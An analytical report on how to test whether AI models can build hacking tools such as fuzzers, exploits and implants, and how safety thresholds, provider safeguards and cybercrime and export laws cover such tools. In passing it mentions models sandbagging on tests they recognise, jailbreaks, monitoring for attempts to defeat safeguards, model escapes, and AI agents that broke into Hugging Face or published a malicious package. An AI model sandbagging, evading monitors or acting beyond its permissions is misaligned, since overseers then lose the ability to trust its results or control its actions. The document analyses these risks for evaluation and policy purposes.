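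Deciding whether to let the novices use a chatbot is difficult. Real novices would use one, but it might fix a bad tool for them, so the result would partly measure the chatbot. Running the trial with and without a chatbot would separate the two effects but double the number of people needed. People also vary far more than computers running the same program, so each group would probably need dozens of participants. That makes this variant much more expensive than the rest of the test.

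### Problems and possible answers

Known bugs are usually public, so a good result may partly reflect what the model remembers from training, as Irregular warns. Freezing the tool reduces this problem, because the model can then use only what it wrote into the tool. The evaluator can also limit the tool's size and search its code for the names of held-out programs.

Such a search would miss subtler recall. For example, a model might write a checker for exactly the kinds of mistake that Magma contains. It's debatable whether that is cheating, since a human expert would use the same knowledge.

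A more reliable method is to freeze the tool today and run it in six months on versions of programs from before the freeze. The evaluator would count the bugs it finds that maintainers discovered and fixed in the meantime. The model could not have learned about those bugs from public reports, because none would have existed when it built the tool. The drawbacks are that the evaluator has to wait and can't control how many bugs turn up. But the evaluator can store frozen tools from several models and run them all on the same targets on the same day.

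Most of these tools would rely heavily on existing engines, so separating the model's contribution from the engine's is as hard as it was with fuzz harnesses. Subtracting the standard fuzzer's finds helps only if the model built on the same engine. Schloegel and colleagues demonstrated a sharper check on DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary method to decide how to vary its inputs. They replaced that method with random choice, changed nothing else, and found no significant difference in coverage. An evaluator could likewise replace whatever part the model wrote with a trivial substitute. If the tool still finds 50 of the 54 bugs, the model contributed very little.

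The result will also depend on how long the model has to build. Two hours may be enough for an exploit but far too short for a tool that a person would spend weeks on. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to raise such limits until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped. In their own test, allowing more than 40 rounds per attempt did not help. Evaluators of tool-building could try time limits of one, ten and 100 hours and plot the results.

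Build time also raises a question of fairness. Schloegel and colleagues criticise four papers for giving a new fuzzer extra time to prepare without counting it. The frozen-tool test deliberately leaves build time uncounted, because the tool is built for use in later runs. But the evaluator should publish the build time, so that others can work out how many targets the tool must be used on to save as much time as it took to build.

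A model may also do worse in a test than it could, either because its safety training makes it hold back or because it has recognised the test and is deliberately underperforming. No test can fully rule this out, so a bad tool doesn't prove that the model can't build a good one. The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by reporting the best of the independent builds as well as the median, since one good tool is enough to show the ability. The evaluator can also give the same model a harmless programming job of similar difficulty, and investigate further if it writes, for example, an excellent file converter but a poor fuzzer. Retraining the model on its own successes, as Wei and colleagues did, might also bring out unused ability, but this can't be done if the model never succeeds.

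A successful test would also produce a working hacking tool, which is far easier to steal or leak than a model's skill. The evaluator can keep the tools in an isolated laboratory, publish scores without code, and report any new flaws privately to the software's maintainers, as Irregular does. Given the escapes of July 2026, the build phase should have no connection to the held-out programs or the scoring system.

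Some of the necessary software exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* is a free package for setting up tests of AI agents. It helps designers easily produce variants of a test, such as versions with different instructions, and encourages them to check that each one is solvable. It could run the build phase and the handover to a weaker model. But the institute presents it as a way to test agents, so an evaluator would probably have to add the part that runs a frozen tool alone.

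### How far defensive tools can stand in

Evaluators could avoid much of the danger by asking models to build the kinds of tools that developers already use. A model could write a fuzz harness for one release of a library, and the evaluator could run it on other releases with known bugs. Maintainers have already fixed those bugs, so the results would help an attacker only against people who haven't updated. The test would also show whether the harness keeps working as the library changes.

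Sheng and colleagues have released the 100 human-written harnesses from their comparison, which they had checked for mistakes. These harnesses, from 39 projects, could supply the expert's side of the proposed comparison, though the match would be imperfect because the people who wrote them didn't work to a fixed budget.

Old versions of software are safer to test on, but their bugs are more likely to be in the model's training data. The best compromise is probably to use bugs that maintainers fixed after the model's training ended, in software that most users have since updated.

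For tools that find flaws, a defensive test is nearly the real thing, because an attacker and a maintainer can use the same harness. Most of the AI-written tools found in real attacks did something else, however, and the harmless counterparts of those tools vary in how much they would reveal:

| Tool used or prepared for attacks | Possible harmless counterpart | What the counterpart would miss |
|---|---|---|
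| auto_scan, which collected passwords and keys | a scanner for fake passwords planted in prepared files | very little |
| The FortiGate attacker's reconnaissance tool | a program that lists the machines on a simulated network | the disorder of real networks |
| The login exploit | a program that checks whether a fix works on several versions | finding the flaw and working around defences |
| VoidLink | software for managing cloud servers remotely | hiding from the owner and from security products |

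A model that does well at the harmless version of auto_scan can almost certainly write the harmful one. Building remote-management software is much weaker evidence that a model could build VoidLink, because an implant's usefulness depends largely on being hard to notice, and legitimate software has little need for stealth.

A defensive test also measures a model's ability without interference from refusals. A model might write an excellent server-management program but refuse to write an implant, so its score on the program would indicate what someone could get from it if its safeguards failed. A secure laboratory could check how well the harmless versions predict the harmful ones by testing a few models on both and comparing their rankings. If the rankings matched, other evaluators could rely more on the harmless versions, and fewer people would need to have AI models write real attack tools.

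## What safety thresholds, safeguards and laws do about tools

AI developers use tests partly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds (levels of ability at which a model could cause serious harm) and describe the protections a model needs once it reaches them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member of the group treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, though thresholds can be difficult to set and test.

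Would a model cross any of these thresholds if it were bad at breaking into systems itself but wrote excellent fuzzers, scanners and exploits for other people to run?

### Copying itself and speeding up AI research

Some of the best-known thresholds concern a model that gets out of human control or makes AI progress much faster, and the toolmaking model does neither.

A model replicates itself by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to another computer and keeping itself running there. But a fuzzer can spread to a thousand machines without any copy of the weights leaving the provider's data centre.

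Developers also give replication less weight than they used to. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously originally triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this threshold a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, and replication isn't among the four thresholds in the current policy. OpenAI treats replication as a research category, separate from the risks for which it sets thresholds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

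The thresholds for AI research also have little to do with fuzzers. They concern models that automate or speed up AI research, and finding 50 bugs in an image library doesn't speed up work on the next AI model. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Google has a similar threshold for a model that has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially.

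Part of Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in several fields, including "weapons development", which could arguably include cyberweapons. But the model would have to do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or speed it up dramatically, so one person using a model to build a password scanner wouldn't meet the threshold. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research.

A model that could replace a company's researchers could presumably also write a good fuzzer, so these thresholds would eventually cover the models that are best at building tools, but only very late. Attackers built VoidLink and auto_scan with coding assistants that no developer is known to have placed above such a threshold.

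Pipelines that work with any model come a little closer to replication. The ARTEX agents that used stolen AI keys to find more keys partly sustained their own campaign. But the models stayed on their providers' servers, so a test of whether a model can copy itself would also miss this kind of persistence.

### What the cyber thresholds count

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, has the cyber threshold best suited to toolmaking. It covers help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of an attack, which includes both writing and using the software. A model reaches the threshold when it gives attackers enough "uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that builds hacking tools would reach it if those tools added that much harm, whoever ran them.

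Safety thresholds might not cover smaller harms. For chemical and biological weapons, Google has a lower level for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for cyberattacks, where a tool like auto_scan can do moderate damage to a great many victims.

Google also needs evidence that a model has reached the threshold. It tries to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which probably means agents that run on the model, because Google mentions them alongside the software and extra computing power that evaluators give a model. Read generously, the phrase could also include tools the model builds. The published Google DeepMind tests scored even malware development by whether the model captured a flag.

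OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The High level for cyber covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A fuzzer automates discovery but not exploitation, so it is debatable whether a model that builds one reaches the High level.

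*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the word "automating" because AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. The toolmaking model would give attackers that kind of boost. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the framework presents automation as only one way to remove a bottleneck, but that would leave OpenAI to judge whether the toolmaking model removes one.

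The Critical level is clearer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the ability to discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and "develop ways to exploit them", with no human directing the individual steps. The model has to develop the exploits but doesn't have to use them on anyone. A model that only built tools could therefore cross this threshold if its exploits were good enough, but not if it only wrote fuzzers, however many bugs they found.

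OpenAI placed its Astra model at this level on September 1, 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, on November 5. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit is a model-free tool, though some may work only on certain kernel versions. So OpenAI's highest level covers one kind of tool, but the level depends on how well protected the targets are, not on how long the tool lasts or whether a beginner could use it.

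These thresholds may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, promises only to "evolve" the framework.

No revised framework appears to have come out by late November, but OpenAI did change its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI contains and monitors its models, so a revised framework might not deal with tools any better.

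Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for the toolmaking model to cross. The company covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the Californian law SB 53. Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for judging models' abilities, but its announcement doesn't define the tiers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document for SB 53 and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also includes risk tiers for cyber offence.

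SB 53 covers hacking tools much more narrowly than weapons of mass destruction. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". A model that writes an exploit for a person to use would fall outside this part of the definition.

### The European code and an example tier

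The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names cyber offence as one of four main risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) restates this risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including by making it much easier for attackers to get started. A model that builds hacking tools could do both without attacking anything itself, so it falls within this risk.

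But the code leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers. METR's example tier is for a model that could "autonomously execute" damaging attacks at no more than the cost of human experts. To reach it, a model would have to solve half of a set of offensive challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The toolmaking model is bad at such challenges, so it wouldn't reach the tier even though its tools contribute to the risk. METR offers the tier only as an illustration and suggests that developers could add tiers for models that help human attackers.

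| Rule | Words that decide the matter | Would a model that only builds tools cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber threshold | "uplift" | yes, if the tools add enough harm |
| OpenAI, High | "automating" | debatable |
| OpenAI, Critical | "develop ways to exploit them" | yes, with good enough exploits, but not with fuzzers alone |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | none on cyber | no |
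| EU code, cyber-offence risk | "enabling" | within the risk, but the developer sets the tier |
| METR, example tier | "autonomously execute" | no |
| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | "no meaningful human oversight" | no |

The cyber thresholds at Google and OpenAI therefore cover at least some of what the replication and AI research thresholds miss. Google's covers the most, because it depends on harm rather than on how a model causes it. But a developer that measures harm mainly with attack tests could still overlook the toolmaking model.

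This matters less for the most capable models. Astra already gets OpenAI's strictest safeguards, whatever a user asks it to build. A cheaper model with mediocre attack scores gets weaker safeguards, even though it might build good tools.

Government testing might help. US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). The article appeared before the deadline and doesn't describe what the tests would measure. Classified tests could use real attack tools and unpublished flaws more safely than public tests could, and developers couldn't train models on them. But outsiders can't check whether the agencies test tool-building.

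### Safeguards while the model is building

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer adds safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most add further layers in case a refusal fails. Anthropic (2026) keeps a plan from October 2024 on its website that describes four such layers:

- access controls, which adjust the safeguards to the kind of user
- classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers as they pass through
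- slower classifiers that examine the same material in more detail afterwards
- procedures for detecting and fixing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards

Anthropic designed these safeguards mainly to prevent the misuse of models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the same kinds can apply to hacking. The first two layers can stop a model from providing a tool. The other two usually act after the user has received the answer, which may be soon enough to interrupt a direct attack that takes days but is too late to take back a program the user has saved.

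For the same reason, a brief lapse in safeguards matters more for tools than for direct attacks. Fixing a jailbreak within a day would interrupt a long campaign of direct attacks, but one afternoon might be enough to build a scanner that works for years. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, since developers and governments don't have an agreed one. A good scale would consider whether users can keep using what they got from a jailbreak after it is fixed.

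### Why a fuzzer request gives so little away

Suppose a maintainer and an attacker each ask a model for a fuzz harness for the same open-source image library. Both provide the same public code, ask for fixes to the same compiler errors and want the test inputs to reach more of the library. Neither accesses anyone else's computer. Their actions differ weeks later, when the maintainer fixes the bugs and the attacker starts writing exploits.

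A classifier given only these requests cannot separate the two. If one requester in 100 were an attacker (an invented figure), the classifier would block an average of 99 legitimate users for every attacker. Some of those users would be maintainers whose software would then keep bugs that attackers could exploit.

Signs of malicious intent become clearer as a tool gets closer to an attack. A request to turn a crash into a working exploit is more suspicious than a request for a fuzzer, though security teams make it too. Software that hides from the owner of the machine it runs on, as VoidLink does, has few legitimate uses outside authorised tests. A list of live targets belonging to unrelated companies is more suspicious still. Refusals and classifiers should therefore work better against implants than against fuzzers.

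Monitoring an account can reveal patterns that a single request doesn't. A provider can notice thousands of repetitive prompts about known vulnerabilities, as Google did with APT45, or one customer studying the same security appliances that attackers are breaking into. But many users produce only one tool, and if someone splits the work between two companies, each company sees only part of it.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own training and tests uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

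This kind of monitoring suits a model that attacks something. Even a perfect monitor would not flag a model that only writes a fuzzer in its test environment, because that model does none of those things.

### Verified access for security professionals

When attackers and legitimate users make the same request, a provider can check who is asking. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red, an access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI started with a few customers and planned to include all approved ones within weeks. METR's example framework requires identity checks before anyone outside the company can use a model's advanced attack abilities. Under its 2024 plan, Anthropic would judge the customer's trustworthiness and the benefits of the proposed use.

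In the invented example, suppose the checks reduce the share of attackers among approved users from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The provider could then let those users build exploits that it wouldn't let anyone else build. It would also have each user's name and a contract with them if something went wrong, which should deter some people.

But vetting is harder for some defenders to pass. A large security company can prove what it does more easily than a volunteer who maintains a software library, though the volunteer's software may be just as widely used. A criminal can also steal an approved customer's account or the tools that customer has built, and the provider hasn't vetted everyone who might later get a copy of an exploit.

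Verified access also has little effect on tools that any capable model can write. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber may keep most people from getting difficult kernel exploits, but it won't stop someone from getting a fuzz harness from an ordinary coding assistant or an open-weight model. Google's framework lets the company consider such alternatives, so it may decide that releasing its own model adds little risk if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, safeguards across the industry could fall to the level of the least careful company.

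### After the tool is finished

A model provider has no control over a finished tool that runs without a model. If the tool is a pipeline that can call any provider's model, the current provider keeps some control until the operator switches to another.

This weakens a common argument for relaxed cyber thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique quoted above, considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company offers a model only as an online service, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model before anything worse happened. That makes sense for direct attacks, but if users have already built tools with the model, withdrawing it stops them from making more and leaves the existing copies working.

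A provider can still help the people a tool might harm. If it keeps records of what the model wrote, it can warn the maker of the vulnerable software or give security companies a sample to look for. It could also run a similar tool and report what it finds. These steps depend on the provider noticing the tool, which is hard for the reasons above, and on the owners of affected systems installing the fixes.

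### Export controls on intrusion software

Some laws apply to a hacking tool before anyone has used it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states on licensing exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The members share a list of controlled items, which each puts into its own law. In 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software", partly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments.

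A program must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its developer must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also take or change data, or alter how another program works so that the other program runs instructions from outside. An ordinary fuzzer or static checker doesn't meet the first condition. VoidLink's implant probably meets both.

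The list controls software "specially designed or modified" to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. It also controls the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The server program that commands VoidLink's implants could therefore need a licence, while the implant or an exploit script would not need one under these entries. A framework such as exploit_agent, which writes exploits automatically, looks much more like something the list controls.

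AI models are hard to classify. A general chatbot isn't specially designed to generate intrusion software, but OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to exploit flaws. The arrangement also exempts software that anyone can obtain without restriction, which would have covered ARTEX while it was free on GitHub. Limiting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers is a sensible safeguard, but it might make that exemption unavailable, which could bring the model closer to needing a licence. This is only one reading of the text, and countries differ on whether letting a foreign customer use software remotely counts as exporting it.

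The members changed the rules in 2017 to protect defensive work. The controls on technical knowledge now exempt "vulnerability disclosure", meaning sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response". The exemption depends on why someone shares the information and with whom, so it also applies to an analysis written by a model. A researcher can send that analysis to a foreign maintainer, but the exemption would not cover selling it to a foreign broker who collects unpatched flaws.

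### Laws that make some tools a crime

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, goes further than licensing. It requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends someone to use it for one. The article also covers passwords and access codes, the kind of data auto_scan collected.

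The word "primarily" in the treaty leaves out most tools that also have ordinary security uses, and the article exempts work such as the "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A country can also opt out of most of the article, but not the ban on selling or distributing passwords.

Article 6 applies in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program. A fuzz harness would normally fall outside it, even if its user meant to exploit the crashes, because nobody designed the harness primarily for committing a crime. A ransomware kit clearly falls within it, and the person who asked for the kit and sold it has the required intent even if they wrote none of the code.

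Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is broader. It covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form, which is wide enough to include a pipeline that works with any model or a text file of instructions for agents. The article doesn't have to be designed for crime. A person commits an offence by making or supplying it with the intention that it be used for a computer crime, so the fuzz harness could be legal for the maintainer and illegal for the attacker.

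The section also makes it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime. This part worries researchers most, because someone who publishes a useful testing tool may well expect a few criminals to download it. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has substantial legitimate use.

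An AI company would probably not meet this test just because some of its users are criminals, since most programs its models write have lawful uses. A company that kept supplying exploits to a customer it believed was attacking people would be much more likely to meet it, as would someone who kept distributing a framework after learning that most of its users were attackers.

### Researchers' objections to broad controls

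Security researchers objected strongly to the 2013 export rules. An exploit is often the clearest proof that a flaw is real, and the technical description of spyware also fits much legitimate research. A researcher might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to a colleague abroad, while attackers would have ignored the rule. When the US proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

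The rules also led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a phone-hacking contest in Japan in 2015, because moving exploits across borders was legally complicated. Contests like this pay researchers for flaws and report them to manufacturers, so the withdrawal hurt defenders.

Germany had a similar argument over the law it passed in 2007 to carry out Article 6. Some developers took their tools offline because they feared prosecution. In 2009 the country's constitutional court held that the law didn't cover dual-use programs that weren't developed for criminal purposes. The ruling supported the law's defenders, who had argued that the text already protected honest researchers, but developers had spent two years unsure whether the law covered their tools.

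Supporters of controls can also point out that governments responded to criticism. The US dropped its first proposal and returned to the negotiations that produced the 2017 exemptions, and its later rules allow many security exports without a licence. Controls can also affect sellers. In 2016, Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, and the exemptions seem to have resolved the most serious objections about reporting flaws. But AI makes licensing less effective against attackers. Licensing is easier to apply to a company like Hacking Team, which had an office, customers and a product that few others could make. Someone who uses a coding assistant to write a scanner at home has exported nothing and may never need to buy a tool from abroad. Broader controls would mostly burden the companies and researchers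 who apply for licences.

Laws based on intention adapt better, because they apply however someone made the tool. But police have to find the person and prove what they intended, often after the damage is done. These laws also depend on a person having intended something, and nobody at Anthropic had planned an attack when Mythos 5 was responsible for the malicious package on PyPI. It is hard to see who would have committed an offence under Article 6 or section 3A.
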